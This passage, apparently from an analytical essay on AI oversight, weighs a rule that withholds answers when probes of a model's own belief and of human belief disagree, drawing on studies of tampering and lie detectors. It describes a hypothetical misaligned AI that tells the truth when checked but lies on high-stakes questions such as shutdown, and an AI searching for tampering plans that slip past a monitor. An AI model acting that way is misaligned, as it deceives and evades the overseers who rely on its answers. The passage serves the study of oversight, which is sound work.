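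### How much tampering would real detectors catch?

Assuming that a feature catches all 10 cases is generous. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the SmartVault into short computer programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a vault, runs code from a "robber" and a "protector", and then measures the shine, the hardness and the printed contents of the vault. In one example, the robber's code removes the diamond but a rock of the same hardness remains, and the protector's code fakes the other two measurements.

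The researchers trained detectors without true labels for the hard cases. Four techniques distinguished real diamonds from faked ones better than simple baselines did, but none matched a detector trained on the true labels. One technique learned from botched tampering, where some measurements indicate a diamond and others don't, but a very capable AI might leave few such examples. On a more realistic test, judging whether code that passes its tests is correct, no technique closed much of the gap with a detector trained on true labels.

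Studies of lie detection report catch rates at a fixed false-alarm rate, which makes them easier to compare with the vault example. The task is somewhat different, because a lie detector detects statements the model believes to be false, while the vault probe would detect whether the model believes a plan is safe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rechecked a probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. After they corrected the code that set its threshold, it caught 73%. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compared six detectors on lies that four models had produced themselves. With false alarms on 1% of honest answers, no detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

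The table applies these rates to the 10,000 vault plans. Everything after the first two columns is calculated.

| Source of the rates | Catch rate and false-alarm rate | Tampering caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illustration above | 100% and 0.5% | 10 | 50 | 1 in 6 |
| Cooney and colleagues, corrected probe | 73% and 1% | 7.3 | 100 | 1 in 15 |
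| Al Zami and colleagues, best detector | 47% and 1% | 4.7 | 100 | 1 in 22 |

Detectors did worse on models that researchers had trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide a behavior or belief. One assumes the user is a woman and uses feminine word forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. On these models, the detectors that used activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.50–0.65, compared with 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.50. A detector at 0.65 with 1% false alarms would therefore catch 31% of lies. A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that same reasoning to verify what the models believed.

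Detectors can also perform poorly when bad cases are rare in their training data. Canavan and colleagues tested whether their methods could tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or more of the training examples were safe, only one method had an AUROC above 0.75. That method, a probe trained on labelled number comparisons instead of those examples, scored 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one. In the vault example, 99.9% of the plans are safe.

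Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors, that they will help as one of several auditing tools, from a strong hope, that they will support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. They think the weak hope is plausible and the strong hope is well out of reach. Monitoring can benefit even if only the weak hope is true, since catching about half of the tampering is better than catching none. But accepting a surprising answer because the model believes it requires the strong hope to be true.

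### A flag on an answer people want

In extraction, a withheld answer usually has no substitute, so abstaining can help only by reducing the number of wrong answers. In the earlier frontier case, people are wrong on 40% of questions, the model is wrong on 15%, and both are wrong on 8%. The table compares the calculated results of four policies on 100 such questions.

| Policy | Answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
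| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust the human-belief feature | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Toss a coin between the features | 100 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 72.5% |
| Trust the model-belief feature | 100 | 85 | 15 | 85% |
| Abstain when they differ | 61 | 53 | 8 | 87% |

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives the standard terms for this comparison. Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those. Here, with abstaining, coverage is 61% and selective risk is 13%.

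If the overseers have no idea which feature is the right one, abstaining improves accuracy by about 14 percentage points over choosing a feature by coin toss. If they are 90% sure and use the feature they favor, their expected accuracy is 82.5%, and abstaining adds about 4 points. If they are certain, it adds only 2. Abstaining therefore mainly prevents errors that come from picking the wrong feature.

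The flags stop 7 of the model's 15 errors, only about one more than abstaining on a random 39% of questions would stop. Even the 2-point gain depends on people and the model both being wrong on only 8% of questions. If that overlap were more than about 9.6%, the unflagged answers would be less accurate than the model's answers overall. At the maximum overlap of 15%, their accuracy would be only 80%.

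Disagreement can predict the model's errors much better on settled questions. In the earlier settled case, abstaining on 3% of questions prevents half of the model's errors and raises accuracy from 99% to 99.5%.

### A candidate that lies when it matters

Average accuracy weights all errors equally. The post *low stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes when no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behavior over a long time. The four-policy table suits such situations, but it could be very misleading about Burns's third candidate, a feature that represents what a misaligned AI system would say.

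An AI that wanted to deceive people would have good reason to tell the truth whenever they could check its answers. A feature that represented the AI's answers could therefore match every trusted label. The feature's errors might fall on a few very high-stakes questions, such as whether a plan would leave people able to shut the AI down.

Suppose the misaligned-speaker feature differs from the model-belief feature on only 10 of 10,000 frontier questions, and the model-belief feature is right on those 10. If the model-belief feature makes 1,500 errors, the misaligned-speaker feature makes 1,510, so their accuracy differs by only 0.1 percentage points. But if an ordinary error does one unit of harm and each of the 10 extra errors does 1,000, the total harm rises from 1,500 to 11,500. The difference in accuracy would greatly understate the value of abstaining on those 10 questions.

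This protection depends on requiring all the candidates to agree. An AI that lied about a tampering plan would probably tell a lie that people would believe. The misaligned-speaker and human-belief features would then both indicate that the plan is safe, and only the model-belief feature would indicate that it isn't. A majority vote would approve the plan, and so would the flag rule if the model-belief feature were missing from the list.

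Nobody appears to have isolated a feature of exactly this kind, but some experiments come close. Al Zami and colleagues had models play deceptive and honest characters, then subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. On three of four models, the resulting direction ranked lies better than probes trained on a single dataset. However, it often responded to wording. When lies and honest denials used the same words, such as "I do not know the answer," the three main versions of this direction did no better than random directions could on two of the models. The direction may therefore track how a deceptive character talks rather than what it would claim is true.

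Jayabahu's game is a small-scale analogue. In some models, final-layer probes trained on conversations with allies ranked the secret bit almost perfectly backwards in conversations with rivals, where the models lied. In those models, earlier-layer probes trained on the same ally conversations ranked the bit perfectly. A system that compared the two layers could therefore flag conversations with rivals while raising few flags with allies.

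Burns also sketched a way to tell which feature represents the misaligned speaker and which represents the model's own belief. He reasoned that a deliberate liar has to keep track of when it is lying, so the questions on which the two features differ should be easier to predict from the activations behind the misaligned-speaker feature. If this worked, overseers could discard that feature instead of abstaining, but it is only a hypothesis.

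### How often would such a rule have to abstain?

One reply is that a rule designed to cover this candidate might have to abstain very often. Ten extra flags in 10,000 are negligible, but nobody knows how often the simulated AI would lie. If it gave a different answer on 20% of the frontier questions on which people and the model agree, the flag rate would rise from 39% to 51%. If it did so on 50% of them, the rate would rise to about 70%.

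There are also many possible misaligned AIs, each with different reasons to lie. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) describes a measure, the star number, that shows why a long list of such candidates would be a problem. The star number is the largest s for which there are a candidate h₀, s other candidates h₁ to hₛ, and s questions x₁ to xₛ such that, among these questions, each hᵢ disagrees with h₀ only on xᵢ. If the star number is infinite, abstentions are not guaranteed to become rarer as correct labels accumulate.

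Let h₀ be the model-belief feature, and suppose each question has a misaligned speaker who lies only about that question. The star number is then as large as the number of questions. Labels on other questions cannot rule out the speaker who lies about the next one, so the system has to abstain on every new question. Burns's short list avoids this by including one misaligned speaker instead of one for every possible lie. The list's protection therefore depends on the model representing only a few such speakers.

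In monitoring, the number of false alarms depends on which way the speaker lies. A speaker that rates every plan as safe adds none. One that rated bad plans as safe and half of the good plans as unsafe would raise about 5,000 flags in the vault example, and overseers would probably start ignoring them.

### Errors that raise no flag

In the frontier case, 8 of the 61 unflagged answers are wrong, and both candidates share these errors. The SmartVault equivalent is tampering that fools the AI as well as people. Christiano and colleagues allow that this could happen when a person devises the trick.

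Such errors could become more common if the AI searches for plans that raise no flag. With a 47% catch rate, about five of the 10 tampering plans go unflagged. If the AI tried 100 tampering plans, about 53 would go unflagged, and it could choose among them. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models to evade the detectors, but they describe such training as an important next step.

Other failures may go unnoticed because there are no labels to reveal them. Canavan and colleagues call these silent failures, and warn that a method's weakness might stay hidden until it fails catastrophically. In the vault example, suppose the probe stops recognizing hidden tampering but keeps raising false alarms. The system would then raise about 50 flags instead of 60. Chance alone would typically move the count by about 7, so overseers might not notice the drop. Reviewing the flagged plans wouldn't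 help much, since people can't see this kind of tampering even when a flag is correct.

Overseers can check a monitor against problems that people find independently. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is good evidence only about misbehavior that people can notice.

Planted tampering is a harder test. Christiano and colleagues imagine one person secretly devising a way to fool another, so that the first person can supply the correct label. But a reporter could pass by imitating a very thorough person who checks for every flaw in the camera's software that people could think of, say 100 of them. It would still miss an attack that relied on physics people don't understand. If a probe like this had replaced the model-belief feature, the attack would raise no flag.

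## What is lost by abstaining, and when is the loss worth it?

Requiring every candidate to agree stops some harmful errors, but it also stops the system from endorsing anything that informed people confidently reject. This is a serious loss, because people would gain most from a superhuman model on questions where it knows better than they do. How much is lost depends on what people can still learn from the system and what they do after it abstains.

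### Why no endorsed answer contradicts confident human belief

The limit follows directly from the flag rule:

1. The system endorses an answer only if every surviving candidate gives it.
2. The human-belief feature is one of the surviving candidates.
3. Every endorsed answer is therefore also the human-belief feature's answer, which is what informed people would conclude.

Even if the model were right about everything, the system would endorse only the answers that people would have reached themselves. Adding trusted labels wouldn't help, because correct labels never count against the human-belief feature. Exceptions can arise only by accident, when a probe measures the feature inaccurately or the feature doesn't match what people would conclude.

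Only the contradiction rule lets through answers on which people are undecided, sometimes even when they lean somewhat toward the opposite answer. For example, if the human-belief feature gives "yes" an 80% chance and the model-belief feature gives "no" a 95% chance, a 90% cutoff lets "no" through because 80% is below the cutoff.

Confirming what informed people already believe is still useful. In the illustrative frontier case, they are right on 60 of 100 questions, but they are right on 53 of the 61 where the system confirms their answer. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains one unit and acting on a wrong one loses four. People who acted on all their beliefs would gain 60 units and lose 160, so they would do better not to act at all. If they acted only on the 61 confirmed answers, they would gain 53 and lose 32, for a net gain of 21. Trusting the model on all 100 questions would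 yield a net gain of 25. In this example, confirmation alone captures most of the gain available from the model, although it gives people no new answers. It captures a smaller share when mistakes do less harm. If a wrong answer loses only one unit, acting on the confirmed answers yields 45 and trusting the model on every question yields 70.

### What a flag reveals

On a yes/no question, people who know their own view can often infer the answer that the system withheld. If they believe "yes" and see a contradiction flag, some other candidate must indicate "no", though the system hasn't endorsed that answer. In the Erdős example, mathematicians who believed the conjecture could have inferred from a flag that something in the model indicated it was false.

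If people can see the individual readings, they can tell which feature tracks human belief, because it matches their own view. They still don't know whether the other feature tracks the model's belief, what a misaligned AI would say, or something unrelated. Someone who reverses their opinion at every flag is trusting whichever feature disagrees with them, and gives up the protection the flag was meant to provide.

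People can't make this inference when they have no view of their own, because a confidence-gap flag then shows that the model is confident but not what its answer is. The confidence-gap rule raised 68 flags in the earlier set of 100 frontier questions. People could work out the model's answer on the 8 that were contradictions, but not on the other 60.

When a question has many possible answers, people lose both the content and the endorsement. If they favor one of ten options, a flag doesn't tell them which of the other nine the model favors. They could find out by asking about each option separately. Suppose people favor option C and the model favors F. The system would flag "Is it C?" and "Is it F?" and answer "no" to the other eight questions, so people could infer that the model favors F. But this works only when someone can list the options. Nobody can list every possible proof or drug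 design. For such questions people usually want the content, and a flag on Erdős's conjecture would not have given them the disproof.

### When is doing nothing the best choice?

When the system abstains, people may still act on their own belief, as they would have without it. To compare the choices, let V be the gain from a right action, L the loss from a wrong one, and r the chance that the non-human answer to a flagged yes/no question is right. Doing nothing has a value of 0.

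- Acting on the non-human answer gives rV − (1 − r)L on average. This is positive when r is above L/(V + L).
- Acting on the human answer gives (1 − r)V − rL on average. This is positive when r is below V/(V + L).

Doing nothing is therefore best only when r lies between V/(V + L) and L/(V + L). If L is four times V, the range is 20% to 80%. If L is 99 times V, it is 1% to 99%. If L equals V, the two limits meet at 50%, and doing nothing is never better than the best action.

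The table applies this to the 39 flags in the frontier case. The non-human answer is right on 32 of them, so r is 82%. All entries are calculated and given in multiples of V.

| Response to the 39 flags | L = V | L = 4V | L = 10V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act on the non-human answer | +25 | +4 | −38 |
| Act on the human answer | −25 | −121 | −313 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When L is 4V, it makes little difference whether an organization follows the model or does nothing, but ignoring the flag is a serious mistake. An organization that installs such a system therefore needs a plan for what happens after a flag, since the default may be the worst option available.

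Doing nothing can also cause harm, such as when a patient goes untreated. If that harm is D, the range in which doing nothing is best shrinks to between (V + D)/(V + L) and (L − D)/(V + L). With L at 4V, the range is only 40% to 60% when D equals V, and it disappears once D reaches 1.5V.

Monitoring usually has the opposite pattern, because rejecting a plan loses little. In the SmartVault example, about 10 of the 60 flagged plans involved tampering. At that rate, running a flagged plan would do more harm than good on average if the harm from losing the diamond were more than five times the plan's benefit. That benefit is probably small, because it is only the plan's advantage over the next unflagged plan.

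### Why the chance of being right is hard to know

To measure r, someone has to find out who was right on a sample of flagged questions, and the questions that people can resolve may not be typical. Suppose a system raises 100 flags, people settle 40 of them within a year, and the non-human answer is right in 36. The rate among the settled questions is 90%, but if nothing is known about the other 60, the rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 36% to 96%.

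Some code-breaking results are easier to check than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that a full attack that runs in a few hours is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. A claim that an attack is somewhat faster than earlier ones is harder to check. Even with a computer-checked proof, an expert may have to confirm that the theorem states the right thing. A track record built on full attacks might not carry over to claims of modest speedups.

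Doubt about what the dissenting feature tracks also lowers r. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a flag comes from a stray whose departures from human belief have nothing to do with truth. People are wrong on 40% of the frontier questions, so the stray would be right in 40% of its departures. Combining this with the 82% for the model-belief feature lowers r to 78%. With L at 4V, doing nothing then becomes the better choice.

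The chance that the model is right when a flag fires may also vary with the stakes. People probably check their beliefs more carefully when a mistake would be costly, which leaves fewer errors for the model to correct. If people were wrong on 10% of high-stakes questions, the model on 15% and both on 5%, the model would be right on only a third of the flagged questions.

The misaligned speaker described earlier, which lies only when it matters, would barely change the average r. If r were 82% on 990 ordinary flags and zero on 10 critical ones, it would still be 81% overall. With L at 4V, following the dissenting feature on the ordinary flags would gain about 100V in total. But if each critical mistake lost 1,000V, following it on the 10 critical flags would lose 10,000V.

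### Flaws in trusted cryptography

In cryptography, informed people relied on something that had a hidden flaw. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about flaws that each company had discovered on its own, during tests of unreleased models, in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind those methods, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies consider them no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

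Hypothetically, if the flag rule had been in use and someone had asked "Is this algorithm secure?", the human-belief feature might have indicated "yes" and the model-belief feature "no". The system would then have abstained. Without further action, people would have kept relying on the human answer and using an algorithm that already had the weakness.

A flag alone could have been useful here, since engineers can replace an algorithm without knowing how to break it. Suppose a switch costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 1,000 if the weakness is real. Compared with doing nothing, a needed switch gains 999 units (V) and a needless one loses 1 (L), so switching is worthwhile if the probability of a real weakness exceeds L/(V + L), or 0.1%. Even a dissenting feature that is usually wrong would justify the switch. But engineers would face this choice for every flagged algorithm, and a needless switch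 would cost far more than 1 unit if it introduced new faults.

Anthropic and OpenAI did have findings, which they reported to the US government. They are moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than planned, and critical systems will finish earlier. They are withholding their methods from the public to keep them from possible attackers, which is different from refusing to believe the findings.

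A blanket rule against surprising results would also exclude discoveries of weaknesses in algorithms not yet in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two findings announced in July. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affects systems in use, but finding a flaw before an algorithm is adopted is much easier than replacing the algorithm afterwards.

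### Better choices of experiments

Scientific research is another way to measure what people could lose. The main test in *TasteVal* compares how well people and models choose experiments on eight AI research problems. Each person or model decides what to try, and the same coding agent carries it out, using up to 40 hours of computing time on a single processor. Jaffe and Sherburn, who designed the test, recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline.

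The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline. This is like reaching the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert.

If a laboratory ran only the experiments that its experts would also have chosen, it would lose the cases where the model chooses better than they do. A flag would rarely reveal which experiment the model would have chosen, because there are far too many possible experiments to list. Abstaining would also prevent little harm, since a bad experiment wastes some computing time and the next score shows that it failed. When a mistake does no more harm than a success does good, abstaining is never the better choice under the break-even rule.

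The loss from holding a model to the experts' choices may also be growing. On these problems, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the problems were deliberately easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component entirely new to the literature, so the test shows models getting better at selecting and combining known ideas.

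Choosing an experiment is also different from judging what is true, and the experts were still better at judging. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation. A laboratory might therefore let a model choose experiments freely but abstain when it and the experts disagree about whether a result is real.

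### The pressure to answer

Developers whose models abstain have to compete with developers whose models don't. As Burns described in 2022, a model that makes only claims people can assess may lose out to less restricted models, while a model trained to make claims people believe may output falsehoods they can't detect. Using the flag rule means accepting the risk of losing out to competitors in order to reduce the risk of undetected falsehoods.

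Christiano and colleagues look for a "competitive" solution, one that needs only slightly more computation than building the same AI without safeguards. A flag rule could probably meet this standard, because probes take little computation to run. But they also want to remove the economic incentive to take risks, and withholding valuable answers leaves that incentive in place. They worry that someone may deploy a risky but effective system despite everyone else's best efforts.

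The way developers score models adds to the pressure to answer rather than abstain. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models from that year on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini. If right answers scored one point, a penalty of even 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of a full point, both models would score below zero, lower than a system that never answered.

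*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains why accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing. Abstaining scores zero, while a guess scores one if it is right and zero if it is wrong. A guess therefore never scores lower than abstaining, and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right. Of the ten popular tests the paper reviews, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reviewed four tests and found that none rewarded abstaining. Developers also use some tests as training signals, which teaches models to guess.

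The 2025 paper proposes telling models to answer only if their confidence is above a stated target t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A target of 80% gives a deduction of 4 points. This is the break-even rule with V = 1 and L = t/(1 − t), which makes L/(V + L) equal to t.

Scoring of this kind can change behavior, but not always as intended. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded a small model for saying "I don't know" to medical questions. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but it declined 41% of the questions and gave fewer right answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained another small model on number problems with a penalty for mistakes. At a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering because its accuracy rose above 75%, the threshold above which answering scores better than abstaining. At a penalty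 of about 9, the threshold was 90%, which the model didn't reach. It stopped answering, even on problems it had always solved before. A flag system that applied one average value of r to every question could discard good answers in the same way.

Telling a model the stakes doesn't guarantee good decisions either. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items when its instructions set a confidence threshold of only 10%. The wording of the option to abstain can affect models more than the size of the penalty does.

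Deducting points for mistakes would also help a disagreement flag less than it would help ordinary caution. In the SimpleQA comparison, the model that abstained more gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only 2 fewer right ones. The flags in the frontier case stop 7 wrong model answers but withhold 32 right ones. Even with a deduction of 4 points per mistake, trusting the model would score 25 on those 100 questions, while the flag rule would score 21. The flag rule scores higher only when the deduction for a mistake is more than about 4.6 times the credit for a right answer.

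### The case for caution

That comparison assumes that the overseers can identify the model-belief feature and trust it. If they can't, they couldn't have gained the 25 points anyway. The realistic alternative may be to rely on people alone. Compared with that, the flag rule loses nothing, because people can still act on their own beliefs and also learn which of those beliefs to doubt.

Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, notes that for high-stakes tasks such as medical diagnosis, researchers favor systems that can abstain. People expect the same of human experts, and often think better of one who stays silent and consults a colleague than of one who makes a mistake. She also cites the argument that an abstention can show a decision-maker which cases need more information. When a flag leads to another test, abstaining may only delay the answer.

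Delay often does less harm than a mistake that nobody can undo. When r is 82% and L is 4V, acting at once on the non-human answer gains only 0.10V on average. If people could instead wait for a reliable check and then take the right action, waiting would be better as long as it preserved more than about a tenth of the original gain. When L equals V, acting at once gains 0.64V, so waiting would have to preserve nearly two-thirds. Waiting is therefore most valuable when errors do great harm and the opportunity will last.

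Commercial pressure to act doesn't show that abstaining is a mistake, because a company may not bear the full cost of its errors. Suppose a wrong action costs society 4V but the company only V. The company then gains on average from acting whenever r is above 50%, while society gains only when r is above 80%. Between those values, competition rewards companies for taking risks that leave society worse off on average. If one developer abstains, its rivals may take those risks anyway, so caution might not work without common rules.

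An opposing argument comes from security. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good reason to investigate a possible flaw quickly, but a weaker reason to trust an unverified answer, because defenders who act on a false alarm can waste time they need for a real flaw.

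People may also need fewer superhuman answers for safety than they want for science. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that advanced AI could be used safely if it answered only plain questions about the world, such as whether people are safe and whether the cameras show what is really happening. Harder questions about what kind of future to build could wait until people had learned more. Under this plan, a system could abstain on many frontier questions without making people less safe.

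But even the plain questions can have answers that people wouldn't guess. If a plan would harm people without their noticing, the true answer to "Will everyone be safe?" contradicts what informed people would believe, so the system could only raise a flag. If every available plan raised a flag, including the plan to do nothing, people would have to choose among them without an endorsed answer.

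## Can flagged answers be recovered without trusting one feature?

When a flag leaves people without an endorsed answer, they can still try to get one by asking the model for a proof, learning enough to judge the question themselves, gathering evidence about which feature tracks the model's belief, or having someone review the flag.

### Checking the answer itself

A proof lets people accept an answer without trusting whoever supplied it. In papers dated December 4, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains two ways a space can match the four-sphere, the four-dimensional counterpart of an ordinary sphere. A topological match needs a one-to-one correspondence that is continuous in both directions, and a smooth match needs one that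 is also smooth in both directions. For example, the function y = x³ is smooth but gives only a topological match, because its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero. The conjecture was that every space that matches the four-sphere topologically also matches it smoothly, and the model found one that doesn't.

The main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. The formal statement it proves is the negation of the conjecture. According to GeekRadar, the public build uses only Lean's standard axioms and skips no steps.

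If someone had put the conjecture to a flag system a week earlier, and the model-belief feature had indicated "false" while the human-belief feature indicated "true", the system would have abstained. Once there is a proof, it no longer matters which feature was which or whether the model was honest, because Lean accepts or rejects a proof based only on the proof itself. As mathematicians accept the result, informed belief changes too, and the disagreement disappears.

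The papers also contain a second disproof, which has no Lean proof yet. It uses a method that Morrison helped to develop (*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026). Morrison jokes that without a Lean proof, "maybe it is nonsense", and has started a project to write one. The conjecture is false either way, because one counterexample is enough. But Lean has not checked the papers' broader results, such as the existence of infinitely many such spaces.

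Lean also doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The two-line version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a, b and c can all be zero. This mistake is easy to spot, and no one could prove the false statement. A more dangerous mistake would make the statement weaker than intended, because a correct proof would then establish less than people believed.

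Something like this happened with the Yang–Mills proof. In October, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts withheld the materials during its review and accepted the proof in November. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and the hard question is whether the theorem is the one announced. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues described comparing the definitions with the standard ones in physics and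 mathematics. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the work the construction relies on, a problem no proof checker would detect.

Comparing definitions can take a lot of work. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's trusted library. The formal classification of finite simple groups has about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and the post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. Running the checker can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The writer's computer ran out of memory, and compiling the proof took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug that affected its soundness, though this is a much smaller source of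 doubt than an unread definition.

Many mathematical results come without a full check. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For one paper on a problem open since 1960, the code proves a corollary instead. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release had a complete Lean certificate. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, all from papers without Lean code, and repaired 14. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider this normal in frontier mathematics.

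Without a formal proof, people and AI reviewers have to read the argument, and both can miss errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI tool for refereeing proofs. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, including one on Erdős's unit-distance problem. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, though the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, OSVerify found a major error in a proof, and GPT-6 Pro repaired it. Three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. Agreement among several AI reviewers is therefore much weaker evidence than a Lean proof.

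The larger limit is that the model has to find a proof. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model fully or partly solved 372 (9%) of the about 4,000 major open problems OpenAI gave it. If the same share applied to the 39 flags in the earlier frontier case, proofs would settle three or four of them. The model might have well-founded beliefs about many of the others, as mathematicians often do about conjectures they can't prove, but there would be no proof to check.

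Outside mathematics, many questions have no equivalent of a proof. A forecast can be checked only when the outcome is known, often after people have had to act. An organization that follows one strategy never learns how the alternative would have turned out. Testing directly whether a plan is safe means carrying it out, which could cause the harm people wanted to avoid.

A formal proof of safety would also need a formal definition of "safe". In the SmartVault, Lean could check a proof that a plan keeps the diamond on its pedestal, given a list of assumptions about the building. But Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the vault's computer memory by exploiting a property of transistors that people don't know about. The assumptions would leave that property out, so the proof could be valid even though the diamond was gone.

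### Helping people understand more

When nobody can check an answer directly, people might still learn enough to judge it. Christiano and colleagues consider this strategy for the SmartVault. People normally learn about the world by reading, experimenting and weighing arguments, which they call "doing science". AI assistants could speed this up until people understood attacks they would previously have missed. If this worked for a flag system, informed belief would move toward the truth and fewer questions would raise flags.

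The obvious danger is that the assistants themselves might mislead people. Several proposals try to prevent this by breaking a hard task into smaller ones, and those into smaller ones still, until a person can evaluate each piece directly. Christiano and colleagues set this danger aside and assume that the assistants are honest. They still find two problems:

- **Explanation may be too slow.** The SmartVault AI gets its knowledge from gradient descent, the training process that adjusts a network's numbers to fit data. People get theirs through changes they can understand. Nothing guarantees that both methods reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. For example, training an AI to predict how proteins fold might cost far less than training one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does.
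- **The best picture of the world may not contain familiar things.** People could instead search directly for the changes to their beliefs that would most improve their predictions. But the best predictive model might have no part that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it would predict the video well and still not know how to answer a question about the diamond.

These are worst-case objections, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works no matter how capable the AI becomes. They think people might eventually, perhaps within a few years of study, recognize how the unfamiliar model corresponds to ordinary objects. A flag system can also benefit from help that works only some of the time, so it matters how much current assistants improve people's judgment.

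One way to provide this help is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or skeptical views. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while advice from a single AI lowered it by 1.3%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a larger gain in accuracy, from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterward. Judges who began with low confidence benefited more. Accuracy also rose on related subtopics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but chance could easily explain that increase.

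Other results are less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which structured help gave people no overall advantage over consulting a model, even though participants in the second study could search the internet freely. The model was already so accurate that it was hard for people to add anything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of oversight methods across four games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger. That is a problem for frontier questions, where the gap would be widest.

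Replacing the human judges with AI judges doesn't clearly help. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. But in the 2026 study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although chance could explain the fall. AI judges may also share more errors than people do with the model they are judging, so their agreement with it would be weaker evidence.

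Shared errors can make assistance look more effective than it is. Suppose assistance cuts human error in the frontier case from 40% to 25%, about the same drop as in the 2026 debate study. The table compares two ways this could happen. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Out of 100 frontier questions | No assistance | Assistance, same shared errors | Assistance, more shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
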